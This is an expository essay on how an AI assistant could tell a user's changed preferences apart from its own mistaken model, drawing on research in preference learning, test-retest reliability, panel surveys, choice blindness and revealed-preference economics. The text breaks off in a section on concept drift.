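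The results matter most for an assistant when circumstances change. A model with the wrong scores can still predict choices well in the conditions it learned from. But Skalse and Abate (2022) found that none of the standard rules guarantees that inferred preferences will pick out the right actions once the discount rate or the effects of actions change, even if the rule is correct. If Mara's new job changes what a long answer does for her, a model that was accurate for a year could fail within a week, even if her preferences stayed the same.

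### If the person has changed

Bobu and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay consistent, and they leave people who change their minds to future work. Suppose their method were applied to Mara, who chose nine short answers and one long one last month, and one short and nine long this month, with only two hypotheses: that she likes short answers or that she likes long ones. Last month's choices give a β of 2.2 under "likes short", and this month's give 2.2 under "likes long". All 20 together are half short and half long, which gives a β of 0 under both. An assistant that analysed the whole record at once would therefore get the same result as if it lacked a feature, although "likes long" was already one of its hypotheses.

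Splitting the record by date would help in this case, because β is high in each half. If she has always wanted long answers about work, and work questions have come up evenly throughout, β will be low in both halves, and only splitting by topic will raise it. If the work questions began on the same day as the long requests, both splits will raise β, and the assistant can't tell from her past choices alone which explanation is right.

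The version for corrections would instead estimate β from how efficient each push is, whether or not the push agrees with the weights the robot has already inferred. If a person used to want the cup high and now pushes it straight down, β is high and the robot updates its weights. That is the right response, but it would be the same if she had always wanted the cup low and the robot's first guess had been wrong.

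*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature, because people who demonstrate a task cannot attend to everything at once. If someone moves a cup past a laptop at a different distance in each demonstration, she may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been busy keeping the cup upright. Her weight for the laptop is near zero in the first case and her β for it is near zero in the second, but the demonstrations look the same. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, has a language model discard those irrelevant to the task, and tells the person which ones it is uncertain about before asking for more demonstrations. It then gives the earlier demonstrations little weight on those features.

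In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the uncertain feature improved the learned preferences by about 2% of the possible range, while further demonstrations without guidance made them slightly worse. Most of the gain seems to have come from the reweighting, since without it the demonstrations that followed an explanation did no better than the others.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the same diagnosis to choose the robot's questions. The robot keeps its conclusions about features the person taught well, discards those about features she neglected, and offers her pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing questions when the robot could ask only a few.

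Both methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed, and they would probably miss a change in the preferences they are most confident about. Suppose someone always kept the cup well away from the laptop but no longer cares about it. The cup's distance from the laptop hardly varied in her old demonstrations, so the robot treats that preference as well taught and has little reason to ask about it. When the robot tells her to concentrate on other features, it also ignores the laptop when interpreting her answers. Even if her new indifference affected those answers, the robot would attribute the effect to something else.

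## How much people's preferences move, and how well people report it

An assistant can learn less about Mara from three long requests in a row if people often choose differently the second time they are asked. The rarer lasting change is, the more evidence the assistant should want before it decides that she has changed. Researchers have measured how common both are, mostly by asking the same people the same questions again.

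### Repeating the same choice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had called one response only slightly better.

Few tastes change in three days, so most of the reversals were probably noise. Suppose each person has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability q. Two choices agree if both go to the favourite or both go to the other response, so the chance of agreement is q² + (1 - q)². This equals 0.68 when q = 0.8. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual favourite would then have been right about only four choices in five. Because the sample is so small, q could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9, and it would be higher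 for some pairs than for others.

People's consistency therefore matters when judging a preference model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) discusses "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people using their past answers. One set of twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, which was about 87.7% of the people's own test-retest consistency, so the people must have repeated about 82% of their answers. A model could exceed that figure, because a person's earlier answer contains noise too. In the three-day example, people agreed with themselves 68% of the time, but a model that predicted their usual favourites would have been right 80% of the time.

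### The reliable change index

Ratings are also noisy. A rating's reliability is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences between them. If many people rate something twice and nobody changes in between, the correlation between the two sets of ratings equals the reliability. Researchers call this estimate test-retest reliability.

Clinical psychologists use reliability to decide whether a single patient has changed. They divide the difference between the patient's two scores by the standard error that noise alone would produce, and call the result the reliable change index. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) gives the standard error as

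SE = SD × √2 × √(1 - reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people at the first measurement. Multiplying it by √(1 - reliability) gives the typical noise in one score, and the √2 is needed because the difference between two scores contains the noise of both. If nothing has changed, the index will fall outside the range from -1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose that users rate how much they like long answers from 1 to 7, with an SD of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.7. The standard error is 1.5 × 1.41 × 0.55, or about 1.16. If Mara's rating rises from 2 to 4, the index is 1.7, and noise could easily explain the rise. If it rises from 2 to 5, the index is 2.6, and noise is an unlikely explanation. If the reliability were 0.5, the standard error would be 1.5, and the same three-point rise would barely pass, with an index of 2.0. If an assistant ran this test on 40 stable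 preferences, on average two would pass by chance.

The result depends on how researchers estimate reliability. When a questionnaire has several questions about the same thing, they can estimate it from how well the answers agree on a single occasion. According to *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, this estimate is almost always higher than test-retest reliability, so using it classifies more people as changed. Test-retest reliability is lower because any real change between the two occasions counts as noise. An index based on it therefore shows whether someone has changed more than people usually do over that interval. Mara could have changed and still fail that test if most other users had changed about as much.

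### Three surveys instead of two

A low correlation between two surveys can mean that the answers are noisy or that people have changed. Changing the time between surveys doesn't solve the problem. Valera explains in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that people who retake a test within days may remember their answers, which makes the test look too reliable, while a wait of several months makes it look less reliable than it is.

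In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third survey can separate the two. Noise lowers the correlation between any two surveys equally, however far apart they are. Real change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between the first and third surveys more than the correlation between neighbouring ones. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second surveys, and so on, then

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

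stability from first to second = r₁₃ / r₂₃

Stability here is the correlation between people's true positions in different surveys, with the noise in their answers removed. *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* (Long, 2025) gives an example in which the correlation between answers is 0.65 for neighbouring surveys and 0.60 for the first and third. The reliability is 0.65 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.70, and the stability between neighbouring surveys is 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92. If people's positions were fixed and their answers changed only because of noise, the correlation between the first and third surveys would also be 0.65. Without noise, it would be 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. The actual 0.60 is much closer to 0.65, so most of the change in people's answers is noise.

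Valera gives a case at the other extreme. Seventy-four adults took a knowledge test before a three-day training course, straight afterwards and again six months later. The correlation was only 0.59 between the first two tests and about half that between the first and third. Heise's formula gives the test a reliability of 0.98, so the first correlation was low because the course had changed who knew more than whom, not because the test was inaccurate.

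Heise assumed that reliability is the same in every survey. In 1970 Wiley and Wiley assumed instead that the amount of noise is the same, so reliability rises when people come to differ more from one another and falls when they differ less. Both methods can give badly wrong estimates in small samples. When Valera applied them to the environmental attitudes of 30 students, both gave a stability above 1 on one scale, which is impossible for a correlation. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that the estimates can vary widely between samples, and that even minor violations of the assumed pattern of change can bias them a lot.

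The riskiest assumption for an assistant is that a person's next position depends only on the current one. If people really wanted something different at the second survey but returned to their old tastes by the third, the first and third surveys would match well, and the formulas would treat the temporary change as noise. Long argues that when this assumption fails, media habits can look more stable than they are. In his example, if the true reliability were 0.9 instead of 0.70, the stability would be 0.72 instead of 0.92. These stabilities also measure only people's positions relative to one another. If every user came to like long answers one point more, stability would still be perfect.

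### Whether a new answer lasts

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied whether people who give a new answer once will give it again. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years. If people have settled views and their answers vary around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. If people update their views, the second answer should predict the third better. Kiley and Vaisey estimated a weight, φ, that is 0.5 in the first case and approaches 1 in the second. For most items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

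One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled views, about half (129) should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change. That is probably too few, because some people who had really changed would also be among the 129. If those who had really changed always kept their new answer and the rest kept theirs half the time, 37 people had really changed (37 + 220/2 = 147). That is still under 2% of the sample and only about one in seven of those who had switched.

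Lasting change was more common where something outside the person helped to maintain it, as with party membership, churchgoing or owning a gun. It also appeared where the thing people were asked about had changed. For confidence in the executive branch, φ was 0.95 in the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel conducted entirely during Obama's presidency. The wording stayed the same, but people were judging a different administration, so their preferences, strictly speaking, may not have changed. On some items, such as whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed any sign of lasting change.

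Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same items with a method that uses all three answers. Treating each item in each panel separately gave them 536 datasets. A model in which people have settled views fitted best in 71% of these, and a model in which people update their views fitted best in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. They recommend presuming that a changed answer won't be permanent. More recently, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covered 609 items from seven surveys in five countries and found that change within people is common but generally small.

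These surveys mostly concern social and political views that people may have held since their teens, and preferences about software are probably less settled. The interviews are also two years apart, so they could completely miss a shorter change, such as Mara wanting long answers for an eight-month project and then going back to short ones. An assistant that ignored that change would serve her badly throughout the project.

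### Everyday preferences before and after an event

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant data on everyday tastes, which they collected to give the simulated users in a test of AI models a realistic rate of change. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those before the event and at the next survey.

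Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events, 17.5% met that standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. The share of events that count rises to 45.7% if a two-point move is enough and falls to 6.6% if a rating has to move by four.

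But the 17.5% describes what followed the events, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with two-week periods without such an event. Some ratings would have moved anyway. If each of the six had a 5% chance of moving three points through noise alone, independently of the others, two or more would do so about 3% of the time. If the chance were 13%, two or more would move about 18% of the time, and noise could account for the whole result. A bad mood that affected several ratings at once would make such clusters more common. The dataset could help settle this because it records which planned events people postponed or cancelled, but the published estimate excludes them.

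It is also unclear how long the changes lasted. The main estimate compares ratings only two weeks apart, so a new taste and a passing enthusiasm would look the same, although later surveys kept asking about the same preferences. The participants don't represent users in general either. All but one of the 160 were aged 18 to 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. For someone like Mara, 17.5% is best taken as a rough upper estimate of how often a planned new experience shifts several related preferences.

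In every survey, participants also predicted their future ratings. Economists have proposed that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, an error called projection bias. If so, the predicted ratings should change less over time than the real ones. Li and colleagues released the predictions so that others could test this, but they don't report how accurate the predictions were.

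### The same research questions five months later

In *DRACULA*, some participants chose again, after five months, which steps they wanted a research agent to take on four of their old queries each. Their new selections predicted the old ones with an F1 of 0.672. F1 penalises both wrongly predicted selections and missed ones. Here it is averaged over the selected and rejected steps, and random guessing scores about 0.5. On the same queries, GPT-5 scored 0.664 when given each user's other past selections, so it predicted people's original choices about as well as their own later choices did.

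Users' consistency ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Some of that spread is chance, because each person judged only about thirty steps again. The study attributes part of the inconsistency to changed goals and audiences. One user first wanted the report to interpret AI hallucinations in a particular way, but rejected this the second time because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights".

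That is how the user explained it, though, and people can also give plausible reasons for choices they never made.

### Explaining a choice

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

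*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) extended the experiment to people who compare AI responses, as workers do to produce training data for chatbots. Fifty participants each chose the better of two responses on a series of trials, and the researchers swapped the chosen response with the rejected one on 200 trials in total. Participants again missed swaps, and some of their explanations described the response they had rejected. Other explanations fitted the response they had chosen, even though the participant had reported nothing odd. This suggests that people can keep some trace of a preference without noticing that someone has reversed it.

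These participants were judging unfamiliar text unrelated to them. Many of the pairs may also have been closely matched, since participants agreed with the data's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Mara would surely notice if she asked for three lines and got three pages. Choice blindness gives more reason to doubt her explanation of a close choice than her statement of which answer she wants.

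### Knowing what drives a preference

People can also be wrong about what generally matters to them. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of invented emails and asked which they would rather have AI help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort they took to write, the importance of the other person and whether they were routine. Across 750 comparisons, effort was the strongest predictor of which emails people chose (a correlation of 0.597), and urgency had no overall effect. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

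Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which seems too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so people ranked the two almost equally. An overall effect of zero can also result from opposing effects that cancel out. Participants tended to want more help with urgent emails that were routine than with urgent emails that were new, although this difference was not statistically significant. The practical loss was also modest. A rule that weighted the factors as people ranked them predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from people's choices.

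DRACULA reports a similar result. GPT-5 predicted users' selections with an F1 of 0.603 from five rules that each user had written about their ideal system, and 0.683 from their past selections. Users then accepted 74.1% of new suggestions based on their rules, 81.7% of those based on the query alone, and 85.7% of those based on their past selections. The rules may have been true but too general to settle particular cases. A request for clear introductions, for example, does little to show whether a particular report needs a section on datasets.

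### Remembering an earlier preference

The reasons people give can change even within one session. Lai and colleagues' participants mentioned urgency or time pressure in 20.3% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end.

After several years, people tend to remember their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. The political scientist Gregory Markus showed this in 1986 with Americans who had given their views on political issues in 1973 and again in 1982. When they tried in 1982 to recall their 1973 answers, their recollections were generally closer to their 1982 views than to their actual 1973 answers.

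Because of this bias, Mara may sincerely say that she always wanted long answers even if her preference has changed. An assistant that believed her would wrongly conclude that its model had been mistaken from the start.

People who expect to have changed can make the opposite mistake. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had taken a study-skills course that did little for them. The students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved. Mara might say that her new job has changed what she likes, even though she would always have wanted long answers about contracts.

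## Why past choices alone often cannot settle the question

A record of Mara's choices doesn't depend on her memory of what she used to want, which may be wrong, but it often fits a changed preference and a mistaken model equally well. More choices of the same kind don't help tell the two apart.

### The argument

Suppose Mara chose the short answer 90% of the time until March and has chosen it 20% of the time since. The case for thinking that her choices cannot reveal the reason goes like this:

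1. The assistant sees what Mara chooses, but only part of the situation she is in.
2. One can describe any shift at time t in two ways. Either her preference changed at t, or it is fixed but depends on an unseen condition that switched at t.
3. Both descriptions give the record the same probability.
4. The record therefore cannot favour one description over the other.

The unseen condition might be a deadline. Perhaps Mara has always chosen short answers 90% of the time without a deadline and 20% of the time with one, and she has been working to deadlines since March. If nine of her ten recorded choices before March were short, and two of the ten after, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.00026, whether her taste changed or the deadlines began. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities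 under each. Here the ratio is 1, so if the assistant started with odds of two to one in favour of a changed preference, the odds will still be two to one after twenty choices or two thousand. Statisticians call this observational equivalence.

An assistant sees only part of the situation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever affects people's choices but is missing from the data, and argues that preference learning nearly always involves some. A system can easily mistake hidden context for a preference. In an example from *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, someone who seems to like staying at home may have a child to look after. Many economists build hidden context into their models. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models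 in which a person always takes the option she values most, and her choices look random only because the observer knows less than she does. An assistant that can read Mara's calendar might rule out deadlines, but it still wouldn't know how tired she was or who else would read the answer.

Any change in preferences can technically be redescribed as a fixed preference that depends on an unseen condition, because the condition could simply be "it is after March". But a condition that consists only of the date just restates the preference change. A real alternative needs a condition that can come and go, like a deadline, and that started in March and has continued since. Whether there is a credible candidate depends on her circumstances.

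The two descriptions give the record the same probability only if each can be adjusted to fit whatever happened. If Mara never has deadlines at weekends, the deadline explanation implies that she still wants short answers on Saturdays, so her Saturday choices could count against it. To keep the explanation, someone would then have to suppose that she also has deadlines at weekends. The record can therefore rule out particular versions of an explanation, but another version usually fits.

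### A proof about biased users

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove an exact equivalence for the related question of whether a user is biased. Their user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some results. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, and she recognises 90% of its successes but mistakes 20% of its failures for successes. She will perceive a success 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 62% of the time.

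An unbiased user whose option succeeds 62% of the time perceives successes just as often as the biased user does. If the two start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, every sequence of choices is equally probable for both. An observer that sees the choices but not the results therefore learns nothing about which user it is watching. If it initially assigned a 30% probability to the user being biased, it will still assign 30% after a million choices.

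The theorem covers users who misperceive results at fixed rates. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could reveal a bias that depends on what the user already believes, but they show that an observer can detect such a bias by intervening.

### Can simplicity or prior knowledge break the tie?

Simplicity doesn't favor either explanation of Mara's shift, because both need the same three numbers: her rate of short choices before the switch, her rate after it, and the date it happened. Simplicity does help when the assistant can see the condition, such as the topic of her questions. If Mara's questions alternate between work and home, and her choices alternate with them, a fixed preference for each topic needs only two numbers, while a changing preference needs a new change every time the topic switches.

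Prior knowledge is more useful. Suppose in a typical month 3% of users start work with deadlines, 1% come to like long answers for their own sake, and either change would produce the same shift. The odds are then three to one in favour of deadlines. But these percentages cannot come from Mara's record, and other people's records are just as ambiguous unless someone also knows their circumstances.

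The tie does little harm while the deadlines last, because both explanations predict that Mara will choose the short answer 20% of the time. But they give different predictions of what she will want once the deadlines end. Economists face the same difficulty when they predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little, so past sales give little direct evidence of what people would do if it were lower. Economists used a model to estimate buyers' preferences and predict the effect of a lower tax, but their prediction depends partly on the model's assumptions.

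### Inferring preferences and irrationality together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result. They divide a person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer has to infer both from her behaviour alone, but any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. More data would not help, because they assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

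Suppose Mara always picks the short answer. Each of these accounts fits:

- She values short answers and picks what she values most.
- She values long answers and picks what she values least.
- She values both equally and picks short ones automatically, as she would whatever she valued.

The first account sounds sensible for this one choice. But if it applied to everything she does, it would imply that she wanted burnt toast whenever she burned it, and that she never makes a mistake.

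Preferring simple accounts doesn't rule these extremes out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. All three extremes are about as short as possible, because each needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A reasonable account is longer because it must also specify which biases a person has and how strong they are in each case, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Any reasonable account also has an opposite of about the same length, in which everything the person wants is reversed and her planner reverses it again.

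Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume that a sensible language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue that reasonable accounts are complex, but don't prove it. Still, they seem right that observers need what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

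A language model trained on human writing has presumably picked up many of them too, and is unlikely to conclude that Mara hates what she keeps asking for. But common sense helps less when two explanations are both plausible. Since March, Mara may have come to value long answers more, or she may value them as much as before but worry more about missing something. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, either her reward function or her planner changed. Many existing methods could not represent either change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring people's shortcomings along with their preferences assumes that the way they behave doesn't change over time.

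Hidden motives can also make the same choices fit many different preferences. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) considers consumers who care what their choices reveal about them. Someone might leave a romance novel on the shelf because the shop keeps records. If this motive can take any form, her choices are consistent with any ranking of the books, because privacy could explain every choice that departs from the ranking. The paper calls this explanation an "alibi". It is also available for the choices of users who know that an assistant remembers their requests.

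### The dispute over beef

Economists have argued for decades over a real case of this problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, people in the United States and Australia ate less beef and more chicken. The usual explanation was that health concerns had turned them against red meat. The industry spent money on promotion and new products to win them back.

Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, asked whether prices, rather than changing tastes, could explain the shift from beef to chicken, as Stigler and Becker's view of fixed tastes would suggest. In both Australia and the United States, beef had become more expensive in real terms and chicken had become cheaper. If people were avoiding red meat for their health, they should also have eaten less pork, but pork consumption rose in Australia and was fairly constant in the United States.

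Most earlier studies assumed an equation for how purchases depend on prices and total spending, then checked whether its coefficients drifted over time. Drift can mean that tastes changed or that the equation has the wrong shape. For example, if the true relation between price and consumption is a curve and an economist fits a straight line, a steadily rising price will produce errors that look like a trend in taste.

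Chalfant and Alston used a revealed-preference test, which needs no equation. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have bought another for less, she shows that she prefers the one she bought. If she later buys the second basket when she could have bought the first for less, no fixed ranking of the two can explain both purchases.

Suppose a shopper buys 6 kg of beef and 2 kg of chicken in year 1, and 2 kg of beef and 6 kg of chicken in year 2. Unchanged tastes could explain both purchases at some prices but not at others.

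| Case | Year | Beef, per kg | Chicken, per kg | Cost of her basket | Cost of the other year's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef gets dearer | 1 | $1 | $2 | $10 | $14 |
| Beef gets dearer | 2 | $2 | $1 | $10 | $14 |
| Beef gets cheaper | 1 | $2 | $1 | $14 | $10 |
| Beef gets cheaper | 2 | $1 | $2 | $14 | $10 |

When beef gets more expensive, she could not have bought the other year's basket with what she spent, so her purchases are consistent with stable tastes even though her beef consumption fell by two thirds. When beef gets cheaper, she turns down a cheaper chicken-heavy basket in year 1 and a cheaper beef-heavy one in year 2, so her tastes must have changed if nothing else about her situation did. With more than two periods, the full test also checks for longer cycles, in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

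Chalfant and Alston applied the test to 72 quarters of Australian data, from 1967 to 1984, and to annual US data from 1947 to 1983. The US data contained no contradictions. The Australian data contained two tiny ones, including one in which the baskets differed in cost by less than a tenth of a percent. Small corrections to the mutton figures removed both. Chalfant and Alston concluded that stable preferences could explain the data, and that earlier studies had rejected particular equations rather than stable tastes themselves. Their test assumes that one can treat a whole country as a single shopper and study meat separately from other goods.

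### How much a clean result proves

The test can easily miss a real change when people's budgets grow. Suppose beef and chicken both cost $1 per kg in both years. A shopper spends $8 on 6 kg of beef and 2 kg of chicken in year 1, and $16 on 2 kg of beef and 14 kg of chicken in year 2. She could not have afforded the second basket in year 1, so her choices are consistent with unchanged tastes. But she may have come to like beef less, or she may always have wanted more chicken and less beef when she could spend more.

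This was a serious problem for the US data. Purchases in two years can contradict each other only if the later year's basket would have cost less than people spent in the earlier year. That was true of only 73 of the 666 pairs of years, compared with 1,088 of the 2,556 pairs of quarters in the Australian data. Chalfant and Alston also adjusted the quantities for the growth in spending and still found no evidence against stable preferences, but the adjustment required them to assume how purchases respond to spending, the kind of assumption their test was meant to avoid.

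Alston and Chalfant (1991) reported simulations in which tastes changed by about as much as other economists had proposed for US meat. The test detected the change only about 25 to 50% of the time. Suppose an economist initially thinks such a change is as likely as not, and the test never detects a change that didn't happen. If the test then found no change, the probability of a change would fall only to between 33% and 43%.

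Tests based on equations have the opposite weakness. In Alston and Chalfant's simulations, using the wrong equation produced statistically significant shifts in demand that did not come from any change in the simulated tastes. They also fitted four common demand models to Australian data from 1970 to 1988. Three showed highly significant trends, and the fourth, the Rotterdam model, showed none. This may be because, in simulations, one of the three, the "almost ideal" model, was likely to show trends whether or not there were any, while the Rotterdam model was less likely to show them in either case. An economist who tried only one model could have confidently concluded either that tastes had changed or that they hadn't, depending on the model.

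In *System Misspecification Testing and Structural Change in the Demand for Meats*, McGuirk, Driscoll and colleagues (1995) made a more careful case for change. They fitted the almost ideal model to US purchases of beef, pork and chicken from 1960 to 1988 and tested its statistical assumptions, most of which failed. They then added an index of magazine articles about cholesterol, weighted by readership, and the share of women with children who had jobs. With these variables, the model passed nearly all the tests. A model in which shoppers adjust gradually to new conditions failed more tests, and so did one that measured awareness of cholesterol by counting articles in medical journals.

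McGuirk and colleagues tentatively concluded that preferences had changed, but noted that another model might fit equally well and imply something else, which is a real possibility with only 29 years of data. Their conclusion also depends on what counts as a preference. Under the strict definition, preferences haven't changed when a shopper avoids beef because she has read about cholesterol, or when a parent cooks differently because a new job leaves less time. The shopper might buy as much beef as before if the news about cholesterol turned out to be wrong, and the parent might do so if the job ended. So even if the model is right, it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed in the strict sense.

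### The smallest change that fits

A test of whether stable tastes are possible does not measure how much tastes would have to change to explain the data. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) calculate the smallest change that would be enough, letting the taste for a single good vary over time while keeping the rest of a person's preferences fixed.

Their method treats a change in taste as a hidden change in price. Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs £5 and a smoker comes to value each pack £2 less than she used to. She will buy what someone with her old tastes would buy at £7, if that person's budget were adjusted to match. Adams and colleagues call the £7 a virtual price. She would make the same purchases if her tastes had stayed the same but smoking now involved an unrecorded inconvenience she would pay £2 a pack to avoid, such as having to stand outside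 in the rain, so this is another case of observational equivalence.

Adams and colleagues also prove that if the amount bought of one good differs in every period, changes in the taste for that good can explain any set of purchases. Finding that a change in taste fits the purchases is therefore not evidence that one occurred. The size of the change needed to explain the purchases is more informative.

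The shopper who bought less beef as it got cheaper may have come to value a kilogram of it w dollars less. The virtual price of beef in year 2 is then 1 + w. At virtual prices, the basket she bought that year costs 14 + 2w, and her old basket costs 10 + 6w. The contradiction disappears when the old basket costs more than the new one, which requires w to be greater than 1. So if only her taste for beef changed, and only in year 2, she must value it over $1 per kilogram less than before. With more periods, a computer finds the taste changes with the smallest sum of squares that make all the purchases fit one underlying set of preferences.

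Adams and colleagues applied the method to British spending on tobacco between 1980 and 2000, when its relative price rose considerably. They followed people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and how much they smoked. Higher prices alone could not explain the fall in any group's smoking. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes had to change more for those who had stayed in school past the minimum leaving age. Among heavy smokers, the difference by education was not statistically significant, and in some years the tastes of the less educated might not have changed at all.

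These figures are minimums, so the true changes may have been larger. They also depend on an assumption. Because the survey interviewed different households each time, Adams and colleagues had to assume that each smoker kept the same rank, from lightest to heaviest, among people of similar education.

An assistant could ask the same question about Mara. If she wants a short answer with probability 0.9, the chance of three requests in a row for long answers is one in a thousand. That chance rises to 5% if the probability falls only to about 0.63, which would shrink the gap between the scores behind her choices from 2.2 to about 0.5, still in favour of short answers. Her three requests could easily come from this weaker preference, so an assistant that concluded she now prefers long answers would be assuming a larger change than it needs to explain them.

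### Recent tests of stable preferences

In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tests whether people have the same preferences when they live with a partner as when they are single, using data that don't follow anyone from one state to the other. The method hypothetically replaces each partner in a couple with a single person. The swap is consistent with stable preferences if the tastes revealed by the two singles' own purchases could also explain what the couple bought. If preferences are stable in general, some mixture of such swaps should reproduce the purchases of all the couples and singles.

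Hubner rejects stable preferences, but the evidence varies between countries. In Dutch data on 605 couples and 463 singles, the p-value rounds to zero. In Russian data, only two of ten combinations of years gave a p-value below 0.05. In Spanish data, four of ten did, but each of those samples included no more than 15 singles. The test is weak when prices vary little, and it assumes that people choose partners for their characteristics rather than for who they are. It also requires enough singles with the same tastes as the people in couples. If people with certain tastes nearly always find partners, the test could reject stable preferences even though nobody had changed.

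Noise is another problem, because in a simple revealed-preference test one careless purchase can look like a change of taste. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) revisits the bets that Slovic and others cite as evidence that preferences are constructed. In these bets, many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one.

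O'Donoghue and colleagues show that noise alone can produce a gap between the bets people choose and the bets they price higher. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the safe bet, but people make more errors when they name prices than when they choose. They might choose the safe bet 90% of the time and price it higher only 60% of the time. The two figures differ by 30 points even though everyone prefers the same bet in both tasks. Under the weakest assumptions, stable preferences require only that each person's two figures be on the same side of 50%.

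By this standard, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments gave statistically significant evidence against stable preferences, even under the strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people. But when O'Donoghue and colleagues used data in which the same people both made choices and named prices, and assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings. In about half the groupings, people seemed more cautious when choosing, and in the other half, when naming prices.

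O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that a rejection of stable preferences could mean either that preferences are unstable or that an assumption about noise is wrong. An assistant that tested Mara's record would have the same difficulty. If it assumed very little about the noise in her choices, a stable preference would fit almost anything she did. With stronger assumptions, it would detect changes more often, but some of those changes would be products of the assumptions.

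## Detecting that predictions have started to fail

An assistant can detect that its predictions about Mara have become worse before it knows why. It compares each prediction with what she then chose, and looks for more misses than noise would produce. Engineers first developed such tests to catch manufacturing faults, and most of the tests need only a record of hits and misses.

### Real drift and virtual drift

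In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the process that produces a model's data. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) defines it as an unforeseeable change in P(X, Y), the joint probability of a situation X, such as the question Mara asks, and her response Y, such as choosing the short answer. Foreseeable changes, such as summers being hotter than winters, are part of the process and don't count as drift. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) shows that drift amounts to a statistical dependence between data and time. Without drift, knowing the date of an entry in Mara's record doesn't help predict what the entry contains.

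The joint probability is a product of two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

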